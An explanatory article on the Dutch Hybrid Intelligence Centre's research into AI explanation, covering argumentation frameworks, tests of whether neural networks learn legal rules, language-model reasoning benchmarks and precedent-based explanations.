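# Explanation and Argumentation Research at the Dutch Hybrid Intelligence Centre

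## The Centre, its questions about explanation, and why it turned to argumentation

The Hybrid Intelligence Centre is a Dutch research programme on artificial intelligence (AI) that works with people instead of replacing them. It runs from 2020 to 2029, according to Leiden University's *The Hybrid Intelligence Centre*. The six participating universities are VU Amsterdam, the University of Amsterdam, Delft University of Technology, and the universities of Groningen, Leiden and Utrecht. Funding comes from Gravitation, a Dutch Research Council programme for large, long-running research consortia. Leiden University's *Gravitation Grant for combining human and artificial intelligence* (2019) puts the award at 19 million euros, and the University of Groningen's *Gravitation Grant for designing Hybrid Intelligence* (2019) at nearly 20 million. The main applicant was Frank van Harmelen, a professor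 of AI at VU Amsterdam. By the end of 2023 the first group of PhD students had almost finished and the Centre was recruiting the next, according to the University of Groningen's *Almost halfway the NWO Gravitation programme Hybrid Intelligence* (2023).

"Hybrid intelligence" means people and AI systems working as a team towards goals that neither could reach alone. The programme's founding statement, *A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence* (Akata, Balliet and colleagues, 2020), splits the work into four aims. Systems should be collaborative (they work in synergy with people), adaptive (they learn from people and from a changing environment), responsible (they behave ethically and within the law) and explainable. Explanation is included because human teams depend on colleagues telling each other what they are doing and why. The Centre wants people and agents to explain to each other what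 is happening, what they want to achieve and how they might get there together (VU Amsterdam, *Hybrid Intelligence*).

### Explanation in the 2020 agenda

According to Akata and colleagues, people look for explanations to form a stable picture of someone or something, which they can then use to predict and control it. The agenda distinguishes explanation from interpretation, which means translating something abstract inside a model into terms that mean something in a field of knowledge. For example, a researcher might test whether a simple regression model can predict a word's part of speech from a single layer of a neural network for language. If it can, the layer carries grammatical information. Lower layers tend to do reasonably well on grammar, and higher ones on meaning. An explanation gives a user insight into how the model came to a decision. A linguist may learn a lot from the layer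 test, but it would not help a customer who wants to know why the bank turned down a loan.

The agenda draws on de Graaf and Malle, who argued in 2017 that people treat artificial agents as if they were human and so expect the kind of explanation a human would give. This suggests that the customer should get an everyday explanation, which accounts for one particular fact, rather than a scientific one, which accounts for general relationships. Everyday explanations are contrastive, selective and social.

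Explanations are contrastive, in that a hospital patient whose scan has moved from Tuesday to Thursday wants to know why it is on Thursday *instead of* Tuesday. Answering that the scanner is free on Thursday doesn't help if it was also free on Tuesday. Explanations are also selective. Many things led to the change, from staff rosters to the order in which referrals came in, but the nurse mentions only that an emergency took the Tuesday slot. People seldom expect the full chain of causes, though Akata and colleagues add that cognitive biases influence which cause people pick. Finally, explanations are social because the person explaining fits the answer to what the listener seems to believe already. In one of the agenda's own scenarios, for example, a robot dog keeps a teenage leukaemia patient company in hospital, explains the medical terms and keeps track of what it has explained before.

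Later projects have adopted much of this list. Utrecht University's *Causal insights*, a Centre project with Leiden on explaining probabilistic models, aims for explanations that are contrastive, selective and interactive. Its test case is advice on lifestyle changes for people with diabetes. The patient should get reasons that refer to personal values and preferences, while the physician should get reasons that refer to medical factors.

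The agenda includes an older, important distinction between a trace and a justification. Since the 1970s, researchers have wanted expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human experts) to give users both. A trace records the steps the program went through, while a justification gives reasons that an output is right, whether or not the system used those reasons to reach it. A tax program's trace might list the rules it applied, in order; its justification would cite the statute. The two are similar if the program works directly from the statute. In a trained model they can be entirely different, because someone may write a good justification for an answer that the model reached in another way.

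Akata and colleagues note that many earlier studies of explanation looked at how users interact with a system and did not ask how to build explanations faithful to what the algorithm had done. Newer methods try to reflect the model more closely. Among those they cite, Koh and Liang's method finds the training examples that most influenced a prediction, and LIME gives a local explanation of a single classification from any classifier.

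### The claim about trust

The agenda also claims that studies "consistently show" that explanations significantly increase users' trust and their ability to assess correctly whether an algorithmic decision is accurate. That sentence has no reference. The findings around it concern whether users want and like explanations, which they could do even if the explanations misled them. Users of early expert systems rated the ability to explain as the most desirable feature, and studies from the early 2000s found users much more satisfied with systems that offered some justification.

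The agenda's claim requires explanations to raise users' trust and improve their judgement at the same time, and these two effects can conflict. Suppose a system gives 100 pieces of advice and 80 are right. An explanation that persuades users to follow all 100 raises their trust but also leads them into 20 mistakes. Following a system's advice when it is wrong is called overreliance. An explanation that helped users catch most of the 20 mistakes would be far more useful to a team, but it might well leave them trusting the system somewhat less.

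Five research questions follow in the agenda:

- How can people and systems build shared representations, of the outside world and of the problem-solving itself, and use them as the basis for explanations?
- Which types of explanation make decision-making more transparent and understandable?
- How can a system communicate explanations so that they improve the user's trust and lead to successful collaboration?
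- How can explanations fit the needs and capabilities of individual users?
- How can one evaluate the quality and strength of an explanation?

The question about communication assumes the optimistic claim, since it treats more trust as the goal. A safer goal would be trust that rises when the system is right and falls when it is wrong. The Centre's more recent wording, in Utrecht University's 2025 vacancy *PhD Position in Justifications in Human-AI Teams for Hybrid Intelligence*, is more open. It includes the question of how AI-generated justifications affect trust and effectiveness in a team, without assuming that the effect is positive or negative. Evaluation is also unfinished, and *Causal insights* still lists measures of explanation quality among the things to be developed.

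### How an argumentation framework works

One group in the Centre, based mainly in Groningen and Utrecht, approached these questions with tools from argumentation theory and the field of AI and law. The basic tool is the argumentation framework, which the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995. It consists of a set of arguments and a record of which ones attack which others, and it is used to compute which arguments a person can accept together.

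Verheij (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as Law*, uses a dispute that fits the idea well. A thief takes Mary's bike, and John later buys it for 20 euros. Who owns the bike? There are three arguments:

- **A:** Mary owns it, because she was the original owner.
- **B:** John owns it, because he bought it.
- **C:** John was not a buyer in good faith, because at 20 euros he could have known that he was buying stolen goods.

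B attacks A, and C attacks B, so the framework is the set {A, B, C} with the attacks {(B, A), (C, B)}. The computation starts with the arguments that nothing attacks. Only C is unattacked, so it is accepted. C attacks B, so B is rejected. B was the only attacker of A, so A is accepted. The accepted set is {A, C}, so the bike is Mary's. C's defeat of B restores A, which argumentation theorists call reinstatement.

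Arguably, A also attacks B, since the two parties cannot both own the bike. Adding that attack changes nothing while C is present, but if nobody knows the price, C is gone, A and B attack each other, and the answer depends on the rule used for acceptance. A cautious rule (the "grounded" semantics) accepts neither. Another (the "stable" semantics) accepts any set of arguments that do not attack each other and that together attack every argument outside the set. Here there are two such sets, {A} and {B}. Dung proposed four acceptance rules. Verheij later found that 11 were formally possible when attack is combined with support, and he considers almost all of them irrelevant in practice, since no lawyer has to choose between them.

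This appeals to people who work on explanation because John can find his own claim in the framework, along with the reply that defeated it. This gives him a contrastive explanation of why Mary, rather than John, owns the bike. The explanation can also be selective, because in a framework with hundreds of arguments he needs only those that bear on his claim. John can also respond. If the bike was a wreck and 20 euros was a fair price, he can add an argument D that attacks C. D defeats C and so reinstates his claim.

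Researchers call a system that allows this contestable. The idea also has supporters outside the Centre. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) argues for building AI agents around it, but acknowledges in a footnote that adapting existing evaluations of human-AI interaction to contestable argumentation systems is "a big open challenge". The advantages in the bike example come from the structure of the framework. Only tests with people like John can show whether seeing the arguments on a screen would help him judge his position better.

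A framework also does not determine whether the user is getting an explanation or a justification. If a program computed its answer from A, B and C, then showing them both explains and justifies the answer. If a neural network produced the answer and somebody assembled the arguments afterwards, they may be excellent reasons for giving Mary the bike without explaining anything about how the network reached its answer.

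Verheij has his own doubts about Dung's approach. It reduces arguments to a graph of attacks, whereas lawyers weigh reasons for a conclusion against reasons against it. His PhD supervisor, Jaap Hage, called such graphs "those cloudy formal structures of yours". Verheij responded with ArguMed, a program for drawing argument diagrams. It kept Dung's analysis of reinstatement but dropped the separate layer of abstract arguments.

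### Verheij's programme: AI modelled on law

Bart Verheij, who holds the chair of artificial intelligence and argumentation at Groningen, co-coordinated the Centre's Responsible line, according to Girona Evidence Week's *Verheij, Bart*. The argumentation work runs across both the Responsible and Explainable lines. Utrecht University's *Aligning designed and learning systems for responsible hybrid intelligence* places the Utrecht-Groningen project on whether knowledge can be recovered from data under Responsible. But Verheij, Henry Prakken and Davide Grossi were also named in 2020 as supervisors of a PhD project whose whole purpose is explanation. Utrecht University's *Explaining data-driven decisions with legal, ethical or social impact to end users* gives lawyers, business people and ordinary citizens as the intended audience.

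The four lines may matter less now. *Hybrid Intelligence*, a description of the Centre by its partner Cultural AI, calls them the "original organisation", and *Causal insights* places its work in a matrix of challenges and use cases, under "Trust and Trustworthiness" and diabetes.

Verheij stated his programme most fully in the 2019 address he gave in Montreal as president of the International Association for Artificial Intelligence and Law. He argued that researchers have treated AI as mathematics, technology, psychology and sociology, and should now try treating it as law. In his view, judges start with a provisional version of the facts, the relevant rules and the conclusion, and revise all of them in critical discussion until the result holds up. His counterexample to the idea that law mechanically applies rules to facts is a Dutch Supreme Court case from the 1960s about a tower bearing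 the words "The Netherlands disarm". The inscription could count as a breach of a provincial landscape regulation, but the court decided that the regulation was not binding here because it conflicted with the constitutional freedom of speech. Nobody could really have predicted this decision by looking up the rules.

AI on this model would consist of "hybrid critical discussion systems", which construct and evaluate different hypothetical perspectives until they find a good answer. "Hybrid" here means that the systems would connect explicit knowledge and reasoning with machine learning.

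Verheij's main complaint about systems that relied on learning alone to predict court decisions was that they gave no reasons, and better accuracy does not answer it. The journal version of *Artificial Intelligence as Law* includes a mock prediction machine for Dutch criminal courts, a button that always returns "guilty". It is right in 91 cases out of 100 but offers very little insight into how to decide on guilt. The serious systems of the time did less well than one might expect. One predicted US Supreme Court outcomes with 70% accuracy, when going by the majority outcome of the previous ten years already gave 67%. Another reached 79% on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, against 50% for random guessing. Those results are from 2016 and 2017 and are a poor guide to what AI can do today. Within the Centre, Verheij and his colleagues later found a model that mostly gave the right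 answers but "not for the right reasons", in the words of the University of Groningen's summary of an interview with him.

Since then, the meaning of "hybrid" has shifted towards including people. In the University of Groningen's *Responsible AI should be capable of logical reasoning* (2023), Verheij hopes that "humans and machines could support each other in a critical conversation". He gave several talks in 2024 under the title "Responsible AI as critical discussion", and his own page describes his subject as good AI as a form of hybrid argumentation. The Lorentz Center's *Hybrid Argumentation and Responsible AI*, on a 2025 workshop he co-organised, defines a hybrid argumentation system as one in which humans and AI systems interact through language, give good reasons for and against the positions they suggest, and thereby improve each other's argumentation.

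A chatbot that gives fluent reasons on both sides of almost any question does not meet the last part of that definition if its user reasons no better afterwards. *Toward Reasonable Parrots* (2025), a position paper from the same workshop, applies the idea to language models. The paper accepts that these models cannot make or justify inferences as humans do, but argues that they should offer arguments that fit the task, consistently back claims with evidence and keep the conversation open, without persuading the user of a decision.

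## Testing whether a system has learned the right legal rule

Researchers can check whether a model gives the right answers for the wrong reasons by training it on decisions that follow a known rule and then testing it on each part of the rule separately. Cor Steging did this with Silja Renooij of Utrecht and Bart Verheij. They were looking for the rationale, which is the knowledge (such as a legal rule) that can justify a decision. Steging is a PhD candidate with the Centre and Groningen, according to the slides of Steging's *Responsible AI* (2022).

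### A fictional welfare benefit

Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, began by repeating a 1993 study by Trevor Bench-Capon, a researcher in AI and law. Bench-Capon had invented a benefit for pensioners who visit their spouse in hospital. An applicant qualifies by meeting all six conditions:

- The applicant is of pensionable age (60 for a woman, 65 for a man).
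- The applicant has paid at least four of the last five contributions.
- The applicant is the patient's spouse.
- The applicant is not absent from the UK.
- The applicant has no more than £3,000 in capital.
- The applicant lives less than 50 miles from the hospital if the patient is an in-patient, and at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient.

The distance condition is odd as policy, but it is a useful test because a network has to combine the distance with the type of patient, since neither helps on its own.

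The rule uses 12 features of an applicant. The researchers added 52 noise features unrelated to the outcome, generated thousands of imaginary applicants, and labelled each one by applying the rule. They then trained neural networks on the features and labels, without including the rule in the training data. The largest network had 37 units between input and output, so the results are about very small networks. The researchers repeated each experiment 50 times and averaged the scores.

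Half the applicants in the training data qualified and half were refused. In "type A" data, each refused applicant fails one chosen condition and has random values for everything else, so he or she usually fails several conditions (4.1 on average in the 1993 study). In "type B" data, each refused applicant fails exactly one condition.

The method for checking the rationale has three steps:

1. Measure the model's accuracy in the ordinary way, and go on only if it is high enough.
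2. Use expert knowledge to build test sets that each isolate one part of the rule.
3. Score the model on those test sets, and compare its outputs with the correct ones.

In the test set for the age condition, for example, every applicant meets the other five conditions, while age and gender vary over their full range. The correct answer therefore depends only on the age condition. This is similar to unit testing in software, which checks one component at a time.

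These are the average accuracies, in per cent, for the network with one hidden layer:

| Training data | Ordinary test (type A) | Type B test | Age condition alone | Distance condition alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 type A cases | 99.0 | 72.4 | 52.1 | 50.1 |
| 2,400 type B cases | 96.1 | 90.5 | 86.4 | 85.8 |
| 50,000 type A cases | 99.8 | 81.0 | 60.2 | 64.4 |
| 50,000 type B cases | 99.6 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 97.2 |

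The deeper networks did about as well. With 2,400 type A cases, all three scored about 99% on the ordinary test and between 50% and 53% on the isolated conditions. Half the applicants in the distance test qualify, so random guessing would score about 50% there.

This fault is hard to detect with type A data because refused applicants nearly always fail several conditions. If someone fails the distance condition and has random values for the rest, the chance of having paid at least four of five contributions is 6 in 32. The chance of being the spouse is one half, as is the chance of not being absent, and the chance of having capital low enough to qualify is about 30%. The chance of meeting all four conditions is therefore about 1.4%. A network that applies only those four will correctly refuse about 99 in 100 of the people who live at the wrong distance, without having learned anything about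 distance. Bench-Capon had already shown that four of the six conditions were enough to classify 98.95% of type A cases correctly.

More data of the same kind did fairly little to fix this. Going from 2,400 to 50,000 type A cases raised the age score from 52% to 60%, whereas training on 2,400 type B cases instead raised it to 86%. The networks could learn the two conditions, but the training data for the full rule did not require them to. When the researchers cut the rule down to age and distance and removed the noise, accuracy was around 98% or higher on every test, even with type A data.

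An isolated test uses only inputs and outputs, so it works on any model. For the same reason, it can show that a network scoring 98.5% on the age test behaves almost as if it applied the pension ages, but not how the network does so.

### Dutch tort law

Steging and colleagues next tried a real statute, the articles of the Dutch Civil Code on when someone must repair the damage caused by a wrongful act. The act must have caused damage, be unlawful, and be imputable to the person through fault, by law or by common opinion. A ground of justification can make some otherwise unlawful acts lawful. The researchers described each case with ten yes-or-no features, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible cases, 112 of which involve a duty to repair.

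Networks trained on 5,000 cases, enough to cover the possibilities, were perfect or nearly perfect. This is not much of an achievement because, as the researchers point out, a lookup table would do the same job. Networks trained on only 500 cases still scored 98% to 99% on the ordinary test. The researchers then tested imputability in isolation on 128 cases, of which 112 were imputable and 16 were not. The same networks scored 91% to 94%, only a little better than the 87.5% they would have scored by answering "yes" every time.

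The paper concludes that the networks "largely ignored the concept of imputability" and reports that they wrongly found a duty to repair in 87.5% of the non-imputable cases. That figure conflicts with the paper's reported accuracies of 91% to 94%. An error rate of 87.5% means 14 mistakes in 16 cases, which would make accuracy on the whole set about 89%. If all the mistakes were on non-imputable cases, as the paper reports, its accuracies imply an error rate of roughly 45% to 70% on those cases. The 87.5% probably describes one network rather than the average of 50.

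The figures for unlawfulness are also inconsistent, but here the reported error rate is lower than the accuracies imply. The paper reports 1.8% on lawful acts, while its accuracies imply 13% to 22%. The networks were clearly worse at imputability than at unlawfulness, but saying they "largely ignored" imputability is too strong, at least for the network with two hidden layers, which got more than half of the non-imputable cases right.

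The cause is probably the same as in the welfare experiment. Of the 912 possible cases without a duty to repair, only 16 fail on imputability alone. A training set of 500 cases contains 250 without a duty, so on average the networks saw only about four in which imputability alone made the difference.

### Whether SHAP and LIME find the fault

Building a separate test for each condition takes work, and developers already have general tools for explaining a model's predictions. *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2021) examines whether two of the most popular, SHAP and LIME, would have exposed the faults in the welfare networks. SHAP uses an idea from game theory. It treats the features as players who jointly produce a prediction and credits each with its average contribution across combinations of the others. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of one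 case, records the model's predictions for them, and fits a simple linear model whose weights show which features mattered.

For the network trained on 2,400 type A cases, SHAP did show enough for anyone who knew the rule to see that something was wrong. Averaged over 500 test cases, gender and patient type were not among the top 20 features, and distance had about as much impact as the noise.

The SHAP chart did not reveal the errors of the network trained on 50,000 type A cases. All the relevant features except gender now had a high impact, and a low score for gender is reasonable because gender matters only for applicants between 60 and 65. The chart looked like that of a network that had learned the rule, but this network scored 60% on the age condition and 64% on the distance condition. It used distance and patient type but combined them wrongly, and a ranking of features by importance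 does not show how a model combines them. The researchers also looked at 120 LIME explanations, which agreed with the SHAP results.

This is a fair warning against treating a sensible list of important features as proof that a model reasons well, but it doesn't rule out that such tools could have found the fault. The study relied on bar charts of each feature's impact. Plotting the network's output against distance, separately for in-patients and out-patients, would have shown the problem. The researchers drew that kind of plot for their own isolated tests.

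### Repairing the rationale

The type B results suggest that a model could be improved by finding the part of the rule it has missed and retraining it on cases where that part decides the outcome. In *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data* (2023), Steging, Renooij and Verheij added this as a fourth step and tried it under less ideal conditions. They generated cases from a model of Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to a fair trial, which other researchers had built with legal experts. Each case consists of 32 factors, which here are the answers to yes-or-no questions about the facts. The factors determine five issues, and the verdict is "violation" if all five hold.

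The paper scores networks on a scale from -100 to 100, where 0 is no better than chance. With 5,000 flawless training cases, the network scored 99.5 on the ordinary test, but 93.1 and 94.9 on the two most complicated issues. After retraining on cases in which every non-violation failed on a single issue, those two scores rose to 98.3 and 99.1. The ordinary score also improved slightly, whereas it had dropped slightly in the welfare experiment. The original fault was much milder here than in that experiment.

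The researchers then cut the training data to as few as 10 cases, flipped randomly chosen facts between true and false, or replaced facts with "unknown". The tailored data gave better results at every size, and the advantage was largest for small datasets, which are common in AI and law. It also gave better results with missing facts, until every fact was missing, and with flipped facts, when fewer than about 30% were flipped.

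Steging and colleagues acknowledge that real errors are less random than this. Related facts may be wrong together, for example, or the recorded verdict may be out of date. Working with real judgments is also harder because Steging and colleagues could generate as many single-issue refusals as they wanted, while a researcher with an archive has to use the refusals in it or make up artificial ones.

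### Why use a network if the rule is known?

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the complete rule. But if an expert can write the rule down, a simple program can apply it without mistakes, so there is no need for a neural network or a method of checking one. The 2023 paper acknowledges that in its own example, given full knowledge of the domain, a structured model of the law would beat the networks on performance, rationale and explainability.

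The researchers reply that they were studying how networks behave, which required knowing the correct answer. They also regard the dependence on experts as part of the design. In a 2022 summary, Steging and colleagues call the method hybrid because it combines knowledge with data and uses human experts to strengthen the system's rationale. The experts choose which elements of the rationale to test, so in principle they don't need to know all of it.

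This reply seems good when people know only part of a rule. A benefits officer who can't write out the whole policy may still be certain about the pension ages. The officer could take applications that were rightly granted, change only the applicant's age, and see whether the model's answer changes at 60 or 65. But none of the experiments tested the method with partial knowledge, and the 2021 paper says that it does not yet specify how to construct the test sets. The reply is weaker when lawyers disagree about the rule itself, as with the disarmament tower, because the expert has no agreed answer to test against.

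Real judgments are also in text form, so lawyers would have to read each one and record its factors before anyone could apply these tests in their current form. The 2023 paper used artificial cases for this reason.

The Centre funded this work. The papers on tort law, on SHAP and LIME, and on imperfect data all acknowledge its support, and the 2022 summary does so for research based on the welfare experiments. The experiments have not gone as far as Utrecht University's plan for the project, which included interactive protocols that would let a user guide a system towards correct knowledge. So far the researchers have designed the tests and the new training data themselves, and the studies do not report whether a judge or a benefits officer could do the same.

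### From small networks to language models

Steging defended the resulting dissertation, *Designing Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, on 1 October 2024, according to Verheij's news page. By then the group was applying the same idea to language models. It presented a first version of this work at a workshop in 2024 and developed it into a short paper for the AI and law conference in Chicago, *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2025). The conference version appeared in January 2026.

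The test consists of puzzles about witnesses. The rule is to believe a witness unless someone testifies that the witness is lying. Alice says that the train is late, Bob says that Alice is lying, Charlie says that Bob is lying, and so on. Each statement is an argument that attacks the one before it, so the statements form a chain-shaped argumentation framework. Charlie reinstates Alice just as the low price of the bike reinstated Mary's claim. In a simple chain, one should believe Alice if the number of statements is odd. A program can generate new puzzles of any length with different names and statements, so models cannot have memorised the answers.

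The researchers tested seven models available in January 2025. On chains of 1 to 25 statements, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 77% of the time and GPT-4o 72%, compared with about 50% for guessing. GPT-4o almost always solved chains of two statements, but did poorly on longer chains of even length, where the correct answer is "no". It did much better on chains of odd length, where the correct answer is "yes", because it tended to answer "yes". A test with only odd-length chains would have hidden this weakness, much as type A data hid the missing conditions.

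OpenAI's o1-preview, a model built for reasoning, solved all 75 chains it received. Its answers show that it sometimes noticed and used the odd-even pattern. Counting works for any simple chain but fails when two witnesses accuse the same person. If Bob and Charlie both accuse Alice, there are three statements, an odd number, but one should still not believe her.

In one such case from the researchers' branching puzzles, Bob and Charlie each say that Alice is lying, and Dan says that Charlie is. Nobody has challenged Bob, so one should not believe Alice. GPT-4o followed the line from Dan to Charlie to Alice, left Bob out of its conclusion, and answered that one should believe Alice. It answered correctly when the researchers gave it the same statements in reverse order, although the order does not affect whom one should believe.

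Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 87% of the branching puzzles correctly, but always answering "no" would have scored 91%. The researchers tested o1-preview only on 262 puzzles that Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o had got wrong, and it solved 240. All these models are now almost two years old, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would do. The puzzle generator will probably stay useful for longer, because researchers can use it to make longer puzzles with more branches as models improve.

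## Explaining a decision by citing past cases

The tests in the previous section need an expert who knows at least part of the rule. Often nobody has written a rule down, but there are plenty of past decisions. Common law courts follow precedent in this situation, and the Centre's PhD project on explaining decisions to end users applied this idea to AI. Utrecht University's 2020 plan for the project treats a model's training data as a collection of precedents, since each row describes a case and its label records the outcome. A citizen who wants to know why a model gave a particular output could then see an earlier case that supports it.

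The planned method was model-agnostic. It would need only the training data and the model's outputs, so it would also work on secret or unreadable models. The project had three aims of increasing difficulty: to generate explanations from the training data alone, to add knowledge from experts or users to them, and to make explanation a two-way interaction between system and user. Wijnand van Woerkom carried out the project at Utrecht and defended the dissertation, *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, on 15 October 2025.

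### Factors, dimensions and the a fortiori constraint

Researchers in AI and law have compared cases by their factors since the 1980s, when Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley built HYPO, a program that generates arguments about trade secret cases. A factor is a yes-or-no feature of a case that favors one side. For example, if a company sues a rival for misusing its secret, having taken security measures strengthens the company's case, while having already told outsiders the secret weakens it. No single factor decides the case, so a judge has to weigh them.

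People don't agree on a scale for weighing factors, but the philosopher John Horty identified a principle that works without one. Suppose the plaintiff won an earlier case. The plaintiff in a new case must also win if the new case has every factor for the plaintiff that the precedent had, and no factor for the defendant that the precedent lacked. Any difference between the cases then helps the plaintiff, so the old result holds a fortiori (with even greater reason).

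Many features are not yes-or-no. A dimension is a feature with ordered values, such as age, where moving along the order strengthens one outcome. Write v ⪯ w if the value w supports a high risk score at least as strongly as v does. For prior offences this is the usual order, so 1 ⪯ 4. For age the order is reversed, so 30 ⪯ 20, because younger people reoffend more often. The a fortiori constraint for any two cases Y and X is then:

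**If Y(d) ⪯ X(d) for every dimension d, then Y(outcome) ⪯ X(outcome).**

An example comes from van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024), in *A Case-Based-Reasoning Analysis of the COMPAS Dataset*. Two people already have a score for their risk of reoffending, from 1 to 10, and a third needs one:

| Person | Age | Prior offences | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 30 | 1 | 5 |
| Man | 20 | 4 | 8 |
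| Woman | 25 | 2 | ? |

The 25-year-old is younger than the other woman and has more prior offences, so her score must be at least 5. The man is younger still, has more offences, and is male, which also counts towards a higher risk, so her score can be at most 8. A score of 4 would break the constraint, but the precedents give no reason to choose 6 over 7.

The same idea gives a measure of consistency, which is the share of cases in a case base (a collection of decided cases) that do not break the constraint set by the others. A low figure may mean that the decisions are erratic, that the data leave out something relevant, or that somebody has put the values of a dimension in the wrong order.

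### Arguing from an imperfect precedent

A new case is often stronger than a precedent in some ways and weaker in others, and then the constraint does not apply. The project builds on a method for such cases by Prakken and Ratsma (2022), in *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*. In their trade-secrets example, a model has found for the plaintiff in a new case, and there are two precedents:

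| Case | For the plaintiff | For the defendant | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent 1 | Defendant deceived plaintiff; security measures | Information obtainable elsewhere; plaintiff told outsiders | Plaintiff |
| Precedent 2 | Defendant bribed an employee | Information obtainable elsewhere; plaintiff told outsiders | Defendant |
| New case | Defendant bribed an employee; security measures | Product can be reverse-engineered; plaintiff told outsiders | Plaintiff (the model's output) |

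The explanation is a dialogue between two imaginary players, a proponent and an opponent of the output:

1. The proponent cites the most similar precedent with the same outcome, here Precedent 1.
2. The opponent points out the differences that weaken the plaintiff's position. Nobody deceived the plaintiff this time, and the product can be reverse-engineered. The opponent can also cite Precedent 2 as a counterexample.
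3. The proponent replies that bribery can stand in for deception, since both are questionable ways to get a secret. Likewise, reverse engineering resembles finding the information elsewhere.
4. With these substitutions, Precedent 1 has exactly the same factors as the new case, so it supports the plaintiff a fortiori. This also answers Precedent 2.

With dimensions, the proponent instead argues that the new case's stronger values compensate for its weaker ones. Suppose a model rates a 50-year-old with five prior offences as high-risk, and the precedent is a high-risk 45-year-old with four prior offences. The opponent points to the higher age, and the proponent answers that the extra offence compensates for it.

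Formally, the citations and replies are arguments in an argumentation framework. An explanation is a winning strategy for the proponent, a set of replies that leaves the opponent without a move whatever the opponent tries. The method is "top-level" because Prakken and Ratsma leave it to someone with knowledge of the field to specify what may compensate for what.

They tried the method on descriptions of 8,124 mushrooms (edible or poisonous), 7,032 telecom customers (cancelled or not) and 500 applicants to master's programmes. A new case usually had dozens of equally good precedents, so the choice of which one to cite was rather arbitrary. Van Woerkom reduced the number by redefining the best precedents as those with the fewest dimensions on which the new case is weaker. If several tie, the best are those that share the most values with the new case.

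| Dataset | Consistent cases | Outcome follows a fortiori from a precedent | Best precedents per case, original definition | Best precedents per case, new definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 98.8% | 99.8% | 82 | 5.6 |
| Telecom customers | 48.4% | 91.5% | 77 | 2.1 |
| Master's applicants | 79.8% | 92.0% | 106 | 2.6 |

The column on a fortiori outcomes shows that in more than 90% of cases the opponent has no difference to point out. This is awkward for the method, because the exchange about differences and compensation hardly ever takes place.

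Van Woerkom also proved that the proponent has a winning strategy for a precedent exactly when the precedent settles the new case a fortiori or the new case's stronger values compensate for its weaker ones. One can therefore define the explanations without mentioning arguments, attacks or games. This simplification is welcome, but it also means the argumentation framework contributes less here than it did in the dispute over the bike. A counterexample such as Precedent 2 can never defeat a citation once the proponent has explained the differences away. The dialogue may still be a good way to present the comparison, though that depends on its readers rather than on the logic.

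The method also needs an order for each dimension. Prakken and Ratsma based the orders on the correlation between each feature and the outcome, whereas van Woerkom used logistic regression, which estimates the influence of all the features together. On the telecom data, logistic regression raised consistency from 59% to 96% in van Woerkom's calculations. On the fictional welfare data from the previous section, it lowered consistency from 71% to 49%, although a fixed rule had labelled every applicant correctly. Consistency probably fell because living far from the hospital helps some applicants and hurts others, so no single order for distance can be right.

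### Does this explain the model?

One objection is that the method justifies the model's output without explaining how the model reached it. Suppose a bank's model turns down a customer because of her postcode. The method could cite an earlier refusal of someone with similar income and debts, and the customer would never learn that her postcode made the difference.

Prakken and Ratsma accept this. Their method has no access to the model, so it can only show which assumptions would make the output defensible, and the user may reject those assumptions. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who wants high-stakes decisions to come from models that people can read, warns that a separate explanation system may lead users away from correct predictions. She argues that such a system must be less accurate than the model it explains, since otherwise it could replace the model. Prakken and Ratsma reply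 that their method makes no predictions of its own, but takes the model's output as given and looks for the best way to defend it.

This answers Rudin's point about rival predictions. However, given a suitable precedent, the method can defend wrong outputs as well as right ones, because the proponent may say that a difference does not matter without naming anything that compensates for it. The user has to judge from the content of the argument whether to trust the output.

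Prakken and Ratsma's tests with real classifiers give some idea of how much the content of these explanations helps. For the master's applicants, a precedent supported the output a fortiori in 95% of the correct predictions and 69% of the incorrect ones, so an output that needed extra assumptions was more likely to be wrong. For the full set of telecom customers, the figures were 97% and 94%, a difference that would help a user very little.

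In the dissertation's last chapter, van Woerkom concludes that language models have not made such methods obsolete, although they readily give reasons and answer questions about them. Studies from 2023 and 2024 found that these models' explanations often do not reflect the real reasons for their answers. An argument from precedent does not reflect the real reasons for a decision either, but the case it cites is real and the user can check every step of the comparison.

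### Bench-Capon's criticism of the hierarchical models

Courts usually reach a decision through intermediate steps. A judge deciding on bail might first use a defendant's record and education to assess the risk of reoffending, and then weigh that risk against the defendant's ties to the community. *Hierarchical Precedential Constraint*, by Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, extends Horty's model to allow such steps, so that one precedent can settle the risk assessment and another the bail decision.

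In *The Role of Intermediate Factors in Explaining Precedential Constraint*, Trevor Bench-Capon objected to this kind of model, arguing that intermediate factors are invaluable for explaining a decision but should play no part in constraining one. *Defending the Hierarchical Result Models of Precedential Constraint* (Prakken and van Woerkom, 2025) discusses an example about a family. Max folded his clothes but was inattentive in class, and his mother Jo let him have ice cream. His sister Emma made her bed but interrupted her teacher. Emma can argue that she should get ice cream too, because Jo ranked good behaviour at home above bad behaviour at school. Bench-Capon thinks that their father Jack could refuse without contradicting Jo, because folding clothes may outweigh inattention even if making a bed does not outweigh interrupting a teacher.

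Prakken and van Woerkom reply that the model with yes-or-no factors does not automatically require Jack to give Emma the ice cream. Max's case binds Jack only if somebody has recorded "tidied her room" as a fact in Emma's case. They then argue that Bench-Capon is really treating the intermediate factors as matters of degree, which their model with dimensions can handle. They give Max a 2 for behaviour at home and Emma a 3, since making a bed tidies a room more than folding clothes does. Max gets a 3 for behaviour at school. Emma has no school score yet, and hers can be lower than his because interrupting is worse than not paying attention. Jack may therefore refuse her the ice cream. If Emma had only been inattentive, like Max, he would have to give it to her.

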